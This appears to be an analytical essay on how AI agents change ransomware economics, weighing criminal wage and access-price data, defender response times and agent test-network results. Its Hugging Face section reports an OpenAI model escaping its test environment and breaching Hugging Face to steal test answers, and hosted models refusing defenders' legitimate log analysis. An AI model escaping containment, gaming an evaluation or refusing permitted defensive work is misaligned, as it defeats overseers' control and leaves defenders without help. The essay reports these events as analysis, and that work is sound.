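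Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, explain attackers' delay in developing new exploits by the large fixed cost of each one. Suppose an old exploit works against 60 companies in every 100 and a new one would work against 80. The new one adds only 20 companies, which may not justify developing it. Once updates have reduced the old exploit's reach to 10 companies, the new one adds 70, and the attacker has a reason to build it.

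By the same reasoning, an affiliate with a routine that works has little reason to spend weeks learning to use an agent. But there are three problems with applying this to post-exploitation. First, reusing an exploit takes almost no work, whereas each new network takes hours to explore, so an attacker who dislikes work has an unusually good reason to give that job to an agent. Second, newcomers have no routine to give up. Third, if agents make exploits easier to develop, the theory implies that new ones should arrive sooner, because criminals in this model avoid new methods only when they take a lot of work.

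### More code, but few more releases

Even if affiliates do adopt agents, a big gain at one step of an attack could shrink before it reaches the end, as happened in legitimate software development. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier. Developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, up to agents that work without supervision, made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes), but worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases.

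Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to steps that people still do, such as reviewing code and managing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the AI-assisted work and the human effort that follows it. This elasticity measures how easily more of one can make up for less of the other. At zero, extra AI work is useless without extra human work, and at high values AI work can replace the human work almost entirely.

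A simple version of the formula shows what 0.25 means. Let X be the amount of AI-assisted work and H the amount of human work, both starting at 1, and give them equal weight:

output = ((X⁻³ + H⁻³) ÷ 2)^(−1/3)

Doubling X while H stays the same raises output by 21%, and making X infinite raises it by only 26%. If breaking in and collecting the money combined in the same way, an affiliate with an infinitely fast agent would earn about a quarter more.

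Demirer and colleagues warn that their estimates may not apply outside software. Review is probably less of a bottleneck for criminals. A programmer reviews code because customers leave when it breaks, but a ransomware affiliate can let an agent damage one victim's network and move on to the next. Getting paid may be a tighter bottleneck, because the victim decides whether to pay. Similarly, in the four app marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, developers launched more new apps but people's total use of new apps did not rise.

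The comparison also gives the other side some support. Hughes and colleagues cite an early-2025 study in which AI tools made experienced developers 19% slower, and say this matches what forum users report. But the newer GitHub data shows large gains in coding, and larger ones for less active developers. A 30% increase is small only compared with 180%, and if ransomware gangs managed 30% more intrusions, the increase would still matter to the companies they hit.

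### What silence can prove

The evidence for this view is mostly what researchers did not find on forums. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that anyone can join the forums they studied, and that their data provides little evidence about invitation-only groups or larger criminal organisations. Somebody who makes good money with an agent has a strong reason to keep quiet. One forum user made this point about AI-generated influencers in 2023, saying that the few who succeed would never want to draw attention to themselves.

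How strongly the forums' silence counts against wide use of agents depends on how likely that silence would be if agents were widely used. Suppose we start with a 50% probability of wide use, and the forums are certain to be silent without it. If wide use would still leave them silent half the time, the silence lowers the probability to 33%. If it would leave them silent only one time in ten, the probability falls to 9%.

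Hughes and colleagues think the second case is closer to the truth. They answer the objection by arguing that a secondary market should have appeared. When earlier tools were useful but hard to operate, people sold help with them, and the forums filled with guides and services. Sellers also have a commercial reason to advertise AI, because the label is fashionable, and users could win respect by showing methods that worked. Even if the most successful criminals talk elsewhere, some of what they know usually reaches the open forums.

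This reply works well for novices, because they go to open forums. If agents had been turning large numbers of beginners into intruders by 2025, some of them would surely have boasted about it there. The reply works less well for professional affiliates, who don't need to ask strangers for help.

The reply also depends on the assumption that a reseller would have something to add to a useful agent. Earlier tools were hard to use, which created a market for assistance, but people can ask an agent for help in ordinary language. Hughes and colleagues themselves report that when forum users asked for bots that could browse online marketplaces, others generally told them to use the AI companies' own products, and no local market developed. People did sell access to AI accounts, and by 2026 they were also advertising AI skills. This looks like the beginning of a secondary market, though in accounts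 and expertise rather than criminal tools.

Another problem is that both studies stop before the cases of autumn 2026. The Dread data ends in January 2026. The Cambridge data continues to July, but the researchers read only 575 threads from the extension, compared with 3,203 from the years before, when most people were using weaker models. Hughes and colleagues themselves expect new criminal markets to emerge if legitimate companies succeed in automating whole jobs with agents, which they thought most had not yet done.

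## The view that defenders gain as much as intruders

Both of the other views hold that agents save intruders something, if only a little. The third view is that defenders, who can use the same models, gain enough to cancel out the intruders' gains. The earlier example shows roughly how large the defenders' gains would have to be. One attempt in five got as far as a ransom demand, and an agent cut the affiliate's labour and overheads from $2,000 to $200. To bring the affiliate's profit per attempt back to its previous level, defenders would have to reduce that one in five to about one in fifteen, which means stopping two-thirds of the intrusions that used to get through.

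### What defenders have on their side

The affiliate who buys the fittings company's login knows almost nothing about its network. The company's IT team knows, or can find out, which machines exist and who normally uses them, and can give that information to a model. The team can also use the best hosted models lawfully, without the risk that the provider will close its account. It can record what happens on every machine, and it needs to interrupt an intrusion only once.

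That last advantage is bigger than it looks. Suppose an intrusion has five stages, from exploration to encryption, and defenders have the same chance q of stopping it at each stage. The intruder then succeeds with probability (1 − q)⁵. To cut the intruder's success rate from one in five to one in fifteen, defenders would need to raise q from about 28% to about 42%, which sounds achievable if a model can read the logs that nobody has time for. Agents may also be easier to notice than people. Columbus (2026), in *AI agents are making security’s breakout-time metric obsolete*, quotes an executive at the security company CrowdStrike who says that human attackers issue dozens of commands an hour and agents about 1,500.

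The formula assumes that defenders get a separate chance to stop an intruder at each stage, and often they don't. If they have only one chance, a q of 28% means that 72% of intrusions succeed. Chapman (2026), in *Stay Ahead of Ransomware*, describes cases in which intruders touched only one monitored machine in a three-hour attack and did everything else from unmonitored ones. In another case they launched the ransomware from an unpatched webcam. Defenders' knowledge of their own network is no advantage against an attack from a device they have overlooked.

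The Five Eyes cyber security agencies hold a cautious version of this view. In a June 2026 statement signed by the heads of six agencies, they advise organisations to use AI in their security operations. They also warn that adversaries are already using AI to move faster, and they don't promise that the two effects will balance. None of the five practical actions they recommend requires AI: exposing fewer systems, installing updates sooner, dealing with unsupported systems, restricting access and rehearsing for incidents. The essay on Schneier on Security calls this standard advice with new urgency, although Schneier thinks any solution will involve defenders using AI.

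Two readers' comments under that essay suggest where defenders might gain most. One reader, posting as Dave, writes that his team spent six months using AI to check its own code, and that the code will now be much harder to attack. Another, Clive Robinson, argues that software developers can work ahead of an attack and spread the cost over all their customers, while each organisation that uses the software has to respond at short notice and pay for its own defence. If Robinson is right, the fittings company will benefit from AI mainly through better software that other people have written.

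Even then, somebody has to install the updates quickly. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) found that, in the first half of 2026, 88% of the attacks the company observed on flaws with published demonstration code came within 48 hours of publication. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, estimates that attackers now start exploiting a flaw an average of seven days before the fix comes out. Better software also doesn't stop an intruder who logs in with a stolen password.

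### How fast intruders move

Defenders can use their chance at each stage only if they act before that stage ends. Security companies publish several easily confused measures of intruders' speed. CrowdStrike (2026) reports breakout time. The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, gives figures for hand-offs between criminals and for how long intruders go undetected.

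| Measure | What it times | Figure for 2025 | Whose intrusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout time | From the first compromised machine to the next | Average 29 minutes, fastest 27 seconds | Profit-seeking intrusions seen by CrowdStrike |
| Hand-off time | From first access by one group to access by a second | Median 22 seconds | Cases Mandiant investigated |
| Dwell time | From the start of an intrusion to its detection | Median 14 days | Cases Mandiant investigated, including espionage |

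Breakout time has fallen from an average of 1 hour 58 minutes in CrowdStrike's 2018 report. CrowdStrike is now moving away from the measure because it thinks agents leave no gap worth timing, though Columbus reports that the company's executives haven't agreed on a replacement. The measure also misses some fast thefts because they involve no lateral movement. CrowdStrike tracks one group that tricks employees over the phone, takes over their accounts and copies data from online services in under five minutes.

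The median hand-off took more than eight hours in 2022. Mandiant attributes the drop to 22 seconds to access brokers who work directly with a second group and install its preferred malware during the first break-in, so the buyer is in effect already inside. The 22 seconds don't measure how long it takes to sell a login, and a broker who advertises the fittings company's login on a forum may still wait days for a customer. But if the company's first sign of trouble is a minor malware alert, it can't assume the alert can wait until the next morning.

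Dwell time rose from 11 days to 14, which Mandiant attributes largely to espionage and to North Koreans who get hired as remote IT workers. The median in both groups was 122 days, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean that defenders are getting worse. It also means that 14 days isn't a good estimate of how long a ransomware affiliate goes unnoticed, and subtracting 29 minutes from it would make no sense.

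Mandiant's figures on who noticed the intrusion are more relevant. In ransomware cases, the victim's own staff or systems found it first 41% of the time. Outsiders such as the police or a security company did so 15% of the time, and in the other 44% the criminals announced themselves. Most of these victims evidently did not use their chance to see every stage. However, a company that stops an intruder in the first hour has little reason to hire Mandiant, so the sample probably omits many successful defences. CrowdStrike's figures have a different bias, since its customers have at least paid for security software.

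Agents had little to do with most of these numbers, and defenders were already too slow for many human intruders. Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI, and CrowdStrike's chief executive now describes the 27-second breakout as "human speed with better tools". In October 2026, Rapid7, another security company, found that human operators still drove most of the attacks it tracked.

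Agents threaten to shorten the time defenders have after the breakout. An intruder who has reached a second machine can't yet demand a ransom. According to SecurityBrief UK, a 2025 report by the security company Sophos found that intruders took as little as 11 hours to reach the system that controls a network's accounts, and three days to finish stealing and encrypting data. A company that missed the breakout could still catch the intruders the next day. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Helped Breach an Enterprise Network in Under 10 Hours* (2026) describes an intrusion that Palo Alto Networks estimates would normally have taken about two weeks of human work. Microsoft sees the same trend across many attacks. Coker (2026), in *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes*, reports the company's conclusion that AI has cut the time needed to find passwords, move laterally and copy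 out data from days to minutes, and that attackers are benefiting from AI first.

### How fast defenders respond

CrowdStrike used to recommend that defenders detect an intrusion in one minute, investigate it in ten and remove the intruder in sixty. An executive at the company told Columbus that this rule is "kind of dead". Intruders take an average of 29 minutes to reach a second machine, so even a team that met all three targets could finish half an hour after that.

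Real responses can take much longer. On 21 September 2026 an intruder used two previously unknown flaws in helpdesk software to break into the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD), a volunteer-run organisation that finds security flaws and warns the people affected. Paganini (2026), in *AI Agent Chains Zammad Zero-Days To Take Over DIVD Systems in Seconds*, writes that an agent gained full control of the helpdesk system within seconds, stole data and moved on to other services.

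DIVD published its own response times, which is rare. It detected the intrusion in 19 minutes, less than the average breakout time CrowdStrike reports. It then took 19 hours to mount a first response, partly because the volunteers had to meet in person and work out a plan. Containing the attack took another nine hours. A model that detected the intruder instantly would have saved only 19 minutes of the roughly 28 hours to containment, or about 1%. A model that helped write the plan might have saved more.

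A professional security team would have been faster than volunteers, but detection and response are separate problems everywhere, and most of the evidence for AI concerns detection. CrowdStrike's threat hunters search customers' networks for intruders, using systems that analyse 7 trillion events and produce 14 million leads a day. No human team could read all those leads, so AI sorts and ranks them and people decide which ones to pursue. The leads result in about 36,000 notifications to customers a year, or roughly one for every 140,000 leads.

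Those numbers measure the size of the job, not how much better AI makes anyone at it. Sophos found that organisations paying an outside firm to watch their networks detected threats twice as fast as others. This comparison is more relevant, but it measures the whole service, including the people, and companies that buy monitoring probably take more care in other ways too. Mandiant's clients found 52% of intrusions themselves in 2025, up from 43% in 2024, but many things could have caused the improvement. To isolate the effect of AI, researchers would have to run a trial like RAND's study of attackers, randomly assigning analysts to investigate the same incidents with or without a model.

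More automation also gives defenders more to investigate. CrowdStrike reports that AI agents now trigger leads at 2.5 times the rate of people. Many companies run their own agents, so defenders can't treat every burst of machine-speed activity as an attack, and a noisy attacking agent will stand out less among legitimate agents that are also noisy.

### The Hugging Face case

The best-documented case of AI-assisted defence comes from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an intrusion that an autonomous agent system carried out from end to end. The system got in through a malicious dataset, gained higher privileges, collected passwords and keys, and moved through several groups of internal machines over a weekend.

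A language model that sorts security alerts helped Hugging Face notice the intrusion. To work out what the intruder had done, the company gave AI agents a log of more than 17,000 events, some of them decoy activity. The agents reconstructed the timeline and listed the credentials the intruder had touched. Hugging Face estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days. That is the company's own estimate for one incident, but it is plausible because language models are good at reading and sorting thousands of log entries.

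The first models Hugging Face tried refused to help because the log was full of real attack commands and the providers' guardrails couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the blocked models as Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company.

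The intruder was an OpenAI model. The software developer Willison (2026) explains that OpenAI was testing an unreleased model's hacking ability with its guardrails turned off, and the model broke out of the test environment and into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. Nobody was after a ransom, so the case is little evidence about criminals' profits, but the investigators would have faced the same problem if a gang had been behind it.

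Advocates of open-weight models took the case as proof that defenders need them. Willison called it the strongest argument yet that unequal access to models is hurting software security. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the White House adviser David Sacks cited it when he argued against limits on American models for tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble. But *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that open models could lead to widespread and potentially devastating attacks.

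The case supports the advocates on one point, that a provider may block defenders in the middle of an emergency even though they can lawfully use the strongest models. It doesn't show that open models help defenders more than intruders, because an intruder can download GLM-5.2 too. Hugging Face itself says the episode is no argument against safety measures on hosted models. It recommends choosing and testing, before an incident, a model that you can run yourself.

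Providers could also fix the problem by approving defenders in advance, which would give security teams what they need without giving criminals anything. Existing schemes fall short. *how openai hacked hugging face*, an account by the security company PromptArmor, notes that Anthropic's verification programme covered Opus and Sonnet but not Fable 5, and that security teams reported blocks even on models with relaxed guardrails. Using Fable 5 also meant letting Anthropic log conversations and have people review them, which many companies could not accept for logs full of customers' data and working passwords.

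### Decoys

Defenders can also try to waste the effort of an intruder's agent with decoys, which are machines, files or passwords that serve no purpose except to attract intruders. Employees have no reason to touch a decoy, so an alert from one is much less likely to be false than an alert about unusual behaviour on a real machine.

Agents may be especially vulnerable to false trails. An agent's next step depends on what it has just found, so a folder of convincing but useless documents can lead to many more rounds of fruitless exploration, and the intruder pays for each one. An agent might continue where a person might get suspicious or bored, although its operator can set limits.

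Amazon's security chief, CJ Moses, told a conference that in July 2026 an agent completed a full attack on one of the company's decoy systems in 12 minutes and 42 seconds, with 94 recorded events and no syntax errors. The agent evidently either failed to recognise the decoy or carried on regardless, and Amazon got a complete record of its methods. But one observation isn't enough to estimate how often agents fall for decoys, and this decoy took up less than 13 minutes of the agent's time.

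Decoys probably waste too little of an intruder's money to deter anyone. In a campaign that Forlini describes, a hacker spent about $5,000 on models to attack more than 1,200 websites, or roughly $4 per website. A decoy that made the agent work ten times as long would add less than $40, compared with the $439 that an average login costs. The delay could help defenders more, if they use it. An extra hour would have made no difference to DIVD, which first responded after 19 hours. Decoys are therefore useful to most organisations mainly as alarms.

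### When nobody is there to act

Alarms are of limited use to the fittings company, because its IT staff all go home in the evening. Sophos found that 83% of ransomware incidents happened outside business hours. If a model identifies an intruder at two on a Saturday morning and sends an email that nobody reads until Monday, the affiliate has the weekend to finish. Even Hugging Face, which has its own AI detection, changed its alerts after the July intrusion so that serious alerts reach a responder within minutes on any day.

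The fittings company is also unlikely to have a tested model ready on its own hardware. In the comments below Hugging Face's account, one reader asked whether small organisations without expensive servers could do anything similar, and another replied that GLM-5.2 runs on four small machines and doesn't cost a fortune. That may be true, but someone at the company would have to buy the machines, set them up and know what to ask the model during an attack, while the intruder's agent needs no such preparation by the victim.

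A small company can get round this by paying an outside firm to watch its network at night, if the price is low enough to be worth it. It can also let security software automatically disconnect any machine that behaves suspiciously. Only an automatic response could keep up with an agent working in minutes, but the software will sometimes disconnect the wrong machine, which at a factory could mean stopping production over a false alarm. Someone therefore has to decide in advance which machines the software may disconnect, and a company that has never made a list of its machines can't do that.

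## What post-exploitation labour costs criminals without agents

An agent can't save an affiliate more than the affiliate now spends on post-exploitation labour. Leaked records from two ransomware groups, Conti and Black Basta, and studies of underground job advertisements give a fair idea of criminal pay. There is much less evidence about how many hours an intrusion takes, though the hours affect the cost at least as much as pay does.

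### Why criminals divide the work

Early spammers had to run a whole business, from collecting addresses and building a website to storing the goods and answering customers. *Framing Dependencies Introduced by Underground Commoditization*, a 2015 survey of research on the underground economy by Thomas, Huang and colleagues, describes how specialists took over the separate jobs. Each job became cheaper because a specialist could do it for many customers and had to compete on price. By 2015 a single scam could involve a dozen parties.

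Every extra party may also cheat, disappear or talk to the police. Criminals can't take each other to court, so forums appoint reviewers to test what sellers offer, and some interview new members and ask for references or proof of past crimes. This takes time and sometimes fails. Police officers have posed as vetted criminals and even taken over whole forums. Campobasso, Rădulescu and Brons (2023) found that successful forum markets resemble each other more than unsuccessful ones do, which suggests that a market needs particular features before criminals can trade well in it.

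Affiliate schemes avoid some of these problems by paying affiliates only a commission on what they earn. Thomas and colleagues note that a scheme can therefore sign up hundreds or thousands of affiliates, most of whom may bring in nothing. *Inside LockBit* (2025) reports that the ransomware group LockBit even charged affiliates $777 to join a low tier, which it used to scout for new affiliates.

Van Wegberg, Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues (2018), in *Plug and Prey?*, examined about 44,000 listings from 2011 to 2017 on eight anonymous online markets to find out which jobs criminals can buy. They started from an economic theory that businesses tend to buy standardised things, because they can easily change supplier. If a job has to fit one particular situation, a business does it in-house or makes a special agreement with somebody it trusts.

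The markets offered something for most parts of a cybercrime, but often only niche products in small amounts. Sales to other criminals came to a little over $8 million over the whole period, nearly all of it in a category called cash-out, where stolen card details sold best. The researchers were puzzled that newcomers weren't buying the parts in large numbers, since the parts seemed to be on sale and the FBI put ransomware's takings at over $1 billion in 2016. They concluded that criminals still could not outsource some critical parts of the work.

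Post-exploitation is probably one of those parts. The buyer can't describe the job in advance because nobody yet knows what the victim's network contains, and a contractor who gets inside could steal the data or sell the access to someone else. The theory predicts that criminals will either employ people for this work or find partners who share the proceeds, and the leaked records show them doing both.

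### What Conti and Black Basta paid

A Ukrainian researcher leaked Conti's internal chats in February 2022. In *Money Over Morals*, Gray, Cable and colleagues (2023) analysed 168,624 messages from 463 accounts, covering June 2020 to February 2022, and traced payments through the Bitcoin addresses in them. They identified $31.2 million of expenses. At least $21.9 million was salaries and $3.8 million was clearly reimbursement for tools and services, so Conti spent far more on people than on these.

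However, most of these people were not intruders. One manager listed a monthly payroll of $146,294 for 81 people, or about $1,800 each, but his teams mainly did development and research. Krebs on Security (2022), a security news site, reports that most Conti employees earned between $1,000 and $2,000 a month. When the group advertised jobs at $2,000, forum users accused it of recruiting "galley slaves", and its recruiters replied that some programmers made $5,000 to $10,000.

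Many people left because the pay was low and the work was monotonous, so Conti was always recruiting. Its salaried staff grew from 62 to 87 in twelve days of July 2021. Two months earlier its leader had wanted to hire 100 more people, most of them for the teams that broke into companies. He evidently thought that more intruders would bring in more money, which is some evidence against the view that skill was never the main constraint.

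Former Conti members founded Black Basta in 2022, and somebody leaked its chats too. *Behind Black Basta* (Yoshikawa, Kasuya and colleagues, 2025) covers about 200,000 messages from September 2023 to September 2024. They came from 49 accounts, 21 of which were active for at least 250 days, mostly during office hours. The group divided post-exploitation into small jobs. One member sorted the results of network scans, three worked on recovering passwords, and others looked after infected machines, deployed the ransomware or went through stolen files.

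ChannelE2E's *Deciphering Black Basta's Infrastructure from the Chat Leak* describes two kinds of intruder in the Black Basta group. Employees worked in two offices, probably in or near Moscow, and often asked the leader's permission to leave their computers for even a few minutes. Independent affiliates were more experienced and worked online with their own teams and tools.

Pay was very unequal. Analyst1's *Inside BlackBasta* (2025) reports that people who phoned victims to pressure them earned about $5 per successful call, or $20 to $50 on a good day. A negotiator probably received a salary plus 1% of each ransom. The member who managed the servers got about 10% of one ransom and 15% of another. These figures cover most of the jobs around an intrusion, but job advertisements better indicate the monthly pay for breaking in.

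### What intruders can earn in wages

Underground advertisements usually call this job "penetration tester", a title legitimate companies also use for people they hire to attack their own systems. *Developers, attackers and designers topped the list of the most demanded IT* (2023), a study by the security company Kaspersky, counted roughly 200,000 job advertisements from 2020 to 2022, but its pay figures come from only about 160 that stated a salary. Median pay ranged from $1,300 to $4,000 a month, depending on the job. Tech Newsday's *Cybercriminals advertising jobs on the dark web* (2023) reports that advertisements for capable attack specialists offered as much as $15,000.

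The second study, Kaspersky's *What does the dark web job market look like in 2025* (2025), used 2,225 vacancies and résumés posted between January 2023 and June 2025. Arabian Business reports the study's average pay for penetration testers as $4,000 a month, twice the figure for developers. Penetration testers are therefore fairly well paid by criminal standards, but they are not expensive for a group that collects even one large ransom a year.

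These figures show what employers offered and applicants requested, which may differ from what was paid. An employer may exaggerate to attract applicants or leave out a bonus, and a group that hires through old friends doesn't need to advertise. There also seems to be no shortage of applicants. Kaspersky's *Dark web attracts laid-off workers, teenagers, and elite talent* (2025) found that résumés outnumbered vacancies by 55% to 45%, and that the median age of job seekers was 24. But this doesn't mean there is a surplus of people who can take over a company's network, and only that would make the work cheap.

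### Why an affiliate's share isn't a wage

Affiliates usually keep about 80% of a ransom. Gray and colleagues examined 32 addresses that had received ransoms for Conti. At 17 of them, the money went directly to two other addresses in fixed proportions. The group's cut ranged from 5% to 40% and was 20% in nine cases. Analyst1 traced three Black Basta ransoms, of $98,320, $149,716 and $756,624, from attacks in which an outside affiliate did the work. The group's leader took about a fifth of each.

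The smallest of those ransoms left the affiliate about $78,000, as much as an intruder on $4,000 a month earns in 19 months. But the employee gets paid whether or not the victim pays, while the affiliate has to buy the login, and perhaps pay a team, before knowing whether any money will come in. In the earlier example, one attempt in five led to a demand and 28% of victims paid, so one ransom would have to cover the costs of about 18 attempts. It also has to compensate the affiliate for the risk of prison, which the employee takes for less money.

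One Black Basta payment suggests how much the split of the proceeds depends on who bears the risk. The group's own people carried out an intrusion that brought in nearly $6 million, and the leader passed on about $2.4 million for the others involved to divide, keeping about $3.6 million. An outside affiliate on the usual terms would have kept $4.8 million and left him $1.2 million. But using his own people meant he also had to pay for offices, salaries and every failed intrusion.

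### What a foothold costs

The average price of access fell from about $1,400 in 2023 to $439 in 2026, according to figures The Record cites from Darkweb IQ, a cybercrime prevention firm. Chapman gives an average of about $671 for 2025.

Darkweb IQ attributes the fall in the average price to an "oversupply of cheap but operationally constrained inventory". Password-stealing malware collects huge numbers of logins, many of which don't let the buyer do very much. If such logins flood the market, the average falls even if good ones cost the same as before. Suppose brokers were selling 100 good footholds at $1,400 each and then added 250 poor ones at $55. The average would drop to $439, although an affiliate who wanted a good foothold would still pay $1,400. Oversupply is a simpler explanation than AI, though the cryptocurrency-tracing company Chainalysis does warn that AI is helping to industrialise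 access.

The dates also fit this explanation better. If the three averages are comparable, about three-quarters of the fall had already happened by 2025, before the release of the models that did so well in RAND's retest. Brokers' income also supports this explanation. Chainalysis traced about $14 million in payments to them in 2025, the same as in previous years. If buyers had lost interest, both the price and the total should have fallen. A lower price with the same total suggests brokers sold more footholds, though Chainalysis can only count payments to brokers it has identified.

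Asking prices can mislead in other ways. Van Wegberg and colleagues found that some sellers who ran out of stock left their listings up at a price too high for anyone to pay. Others listed stolen cards at zero and hid the real price in the shipping costs. An advertised foothold may also sell for less than the asking price, or not at all. The brokers behind Mandiant's 22-second hand-offs work directly with particular groups, so their best footholds may never be listed publicly.

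### The cost of one attempt

These figures are enough for a rough estimate of what one attempt costs, excluding the ransomware group's cut. The estimate also excludes launderers' fees, typically 20% according to Arabian Business, because an intruder pays them only after a victim has paid.

The low labour figure assumes one day's work at Conti's advertised $2,000 a month, the middle figure a week at $4,000 a month, and the high figure a month at $15,000. These durations are guesses, though Palo Alto Networks' estimate of two weeks of human work for one intrusion falls between the middle and high ones. For tools, the low figure spreads LockBit's $777 fee over ten attempts, and the high figure spreads $84,000 a month over 20 attempts a month. Security Affairs' *Leaked Black Basta chat logs reveal internal conflicts* reports that somebody offered the group a private loader, a program that installs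 other malware, at that monthly price. Black Basta's leak site listed about 18 victims a month, so the group probably made more than 20 attempts.

| Cost of one attempt | Low | Middle | High | Measured or assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | $440 | $670 | $1,400 | Measured, as average asking prices |
| Post-exploitation labour | $100 | $1,000 | $15,000 | Monthly pay measured from advertisements and reports; hours assumed |
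| Tools | $80 | $300 | $4,200 | Low and high prices measured, number of attempts assumed; middle assumed |
| Overheads (servers, management, negotiation) | $50 | $500 | $5,000 | Assumed |
| **Total** | **$670** | **$2,470** | **$25,600** | |
| Labour as a share of the total | 15% | 40% | 59% | |
| Smallest ransom worth attempting | $15,000 | $55,000 | $570,000 | Uses the earlier example's chances of success and payment |
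| The same if labour were free | $13,000 | $33,000 | $240,000 | |

The middle column is the most useful for the fittings company. Labour, tools and overheads total $1,800 there, close to the $2,000 in the earlier example. But that example assumed an agent could cut the whole amount to $200. If the agent replaces only the post-exploitation labour, $800 remains even if the agent is free. The smallest worthwhile ransom then falls by 40%, from $55,000 to $33,000, instead of by three-quarters. That still makes many smaller companies worth attacking.

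In the low column, somebody who can already take over a poorly defended network in a day saves only $100 with an agent, and has more reason to care about the price of access. In the high column, an agent could save $15,000 per attempt, though a crew with costs like that presumably succeeds more than one time in five, which would make its smallest worthwhile ransom lower than the one in the table. If the columns are mixed, combining the lowest labour cost with the highest of everything else makes labour 1% of the total, and the opposite combination makes it 96%. Most of this uncertainty comes from the hours, which vary by a factor of 20 in the table, while monthly pay varies by a factor of less than eight.

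Black Basta's staffing offers a rough check on the table's $1,000. About a dozen of the accounts that Yoshikawa and colleagues list belonged to people who worked on post-exploitation. At $4,000 a month each, they would have cost $48,000 a month, or about $2,700 for each of the 18 victims the group listed in an average month. If there were five attempts for every listed victim, the cost per attempt would be about $530. The table's figure lies between these two. The real cost could be lower, since some of the dozen were active only briefly, or higher, since outside affiliates carried out some of the intrusions.

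An affiliate who works alone doesn't pay anyone a wage, but gives up what they could have earned elsewhere. At the median ransom, an attempt brings in about $2,670 on average. Subtracting the middle figures for access, tools and overheads leaves about $1,200 for a week's work. That is only slightly more than the $1,000 an employed intruder would earn without the risk of a run of failures. A typical ransom is therefore a poor reason to become an affiliate, and people are probably drawn by the hope of a huge one. The wage figures understate the difference an agent could make, because if it cuts the week's work to a day, the same affiliate can make five attempts in the time one used to take, provided there are enough good logins to buy.

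### When one person can do several trades

Wages also don't account for the time spent coordinating people. At Black Basta, the person who sorted the results of a network scan had to pass them to whoever broke into the next machine, and recovered passwords had to reach the people who needed them. The leader supervised much of this himself and wrote 83,450 messages in about a year, roughly 220 a day. An agent that explores a network, tries the passwords it finds and reads the stolen documents has all this information in one place, so its operator doesn't have to explain the job to a new colleague or wait for someone who is off work.

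A lone operator with an agent also avoids most of the recruiting and doesn't have to give the agent a share of the proceeds. Conti looked for staff on legitimate job sites as well as criminal forums, and managers gave evasive answers to workers who wondered why their employer paid in cryptocurrency and had no name. Black Basta supervised its members strictly, partly because they didn't trust each other. An expert quoted by Communications of the ACM says the pursuit of money led to internal conflicts and made the group less stable.

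Criminals who rely on other people also risk being exposed by them. In August 2021 a disgruntled affiliate published Conti's training materials on a forum, six months before the much larger leak of its chats. A one-person operation using an agent has fewer people who could leak its material, but the agent's session records can help identify the operator, as they did with the attacker who asked for help with his CV.

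The operator still has to deal with brokers, a ransomware group and launderers. Somebody also has to keep the servers running, which was a problem even for Conti, which had staff for it. An employee once forgot to renew a domain, and the group probably lost control of infected machines as a result.

Hughes and colleagues describe a possible next step, in which sellers combine the separate criminal services into a "crime-gang-in-a-box" and market it as a source of passive income. A beginner would no longer have to find each specialist, but would have to trust the seller, who could keep the best victims or take the ransoms. The seller would also have to explain why he was selling a product that reliably made money instead of using it himself.

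Large groups may gain less from agents than their payrolls suggest. They have already paid to find and train people, and they can hire more for a few thousand dollars a month each. Agents may make the biggest difference to someone who has some of the skills but no team, no reputation on criminal forums and no money to pay staff through months of failed attempts.

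## What agents achieve on test networks, and at what price

The middle estimate for post-exploitation labour was about $1,000 per attempt, or a week of an intruder's time. An agent that costs $20 a run is fifty times cheaper per attempt, but the intruder also pays for the runs that fail. The cost per success therefore depends on how often the agent succeeds, and most of the evidence on that comes from experiments on test networks.

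### The price of a success

The average price of a success is

price of a success = cost per run ÷ success rate + supervision

where supervision includes the time somebody spends watching runs that fail. If a run costs $20 and one in ten succeeds, a success costs $200 before supervision. An intruder who earns $4,000 a month costs about $25 an hour, so half an hour of attention per run adds $125 over ten runs and brings the price to $325. An unlucky intruder pays more than this average. There is a 35% chance that ten runs all fail, and it takes 22 runs, or $440, to have a 90% chance of at least one success.

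The total depends more on whether the intruder loses access after a failed attempt. If the agent can try ten times with the same login, the intruder pays $439 for access once and the total is $764. If every failure alerts a company, which then changes the password, the intruder needs ten logins and the total is $4,715, of which the model accounts for 4%.

Even that compares well with a human attacker. In the earlier example, each attempt cost $1,000 in labour and $439 for a login, and one in five led to a ransom demand, so each demand cost about $7,200. An agent at the costs above would match this if about one attempt in fifteen succeeded. Its success rate on test networks would have to be higher, because a test network always has something to find, while some of the human attacker's attempts fail because the login is worthless.

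### Starting inside the network

In *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?*, Happe and Cito (2025) started their agent roughly where an affiliate with a purchased login would. Professional testers call this an assumed breach. The tester begins inside the company's network and tries to gain the account that controls all of it. The test network was a simulation built around Active Directory, which ransomware groups often attack and which is Microsoft's system for managing a company's accounts and computers.

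One part of the program kept a plan as a branching to-do list and chose the next task. Another carried it out and reported back. Earlier systems mostly needed a person to type in the model's commands or worked on a single machine. This one took over user accounts across a network of several machines without human help, although it had only begun to explore lateral movement. Happe and Cito also note that when an ordinary vulnerability scanner comes across a text file of passwords, it doesn't try them anywhere else, whereas an agent can.

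Palisade Research, which studies dangerous capabilities in AI systems, demonstrated an agent doing more of the affiliate's job. The agent arrived on a USB device, explored, copied out data and spread to other machines without human intervention. Each run cost less than $1. Palisade's summary gives no success rate, so the cost per success can't be calculated from it, but even if only one run in ten succeeded, the model would cost less than $10 per success.

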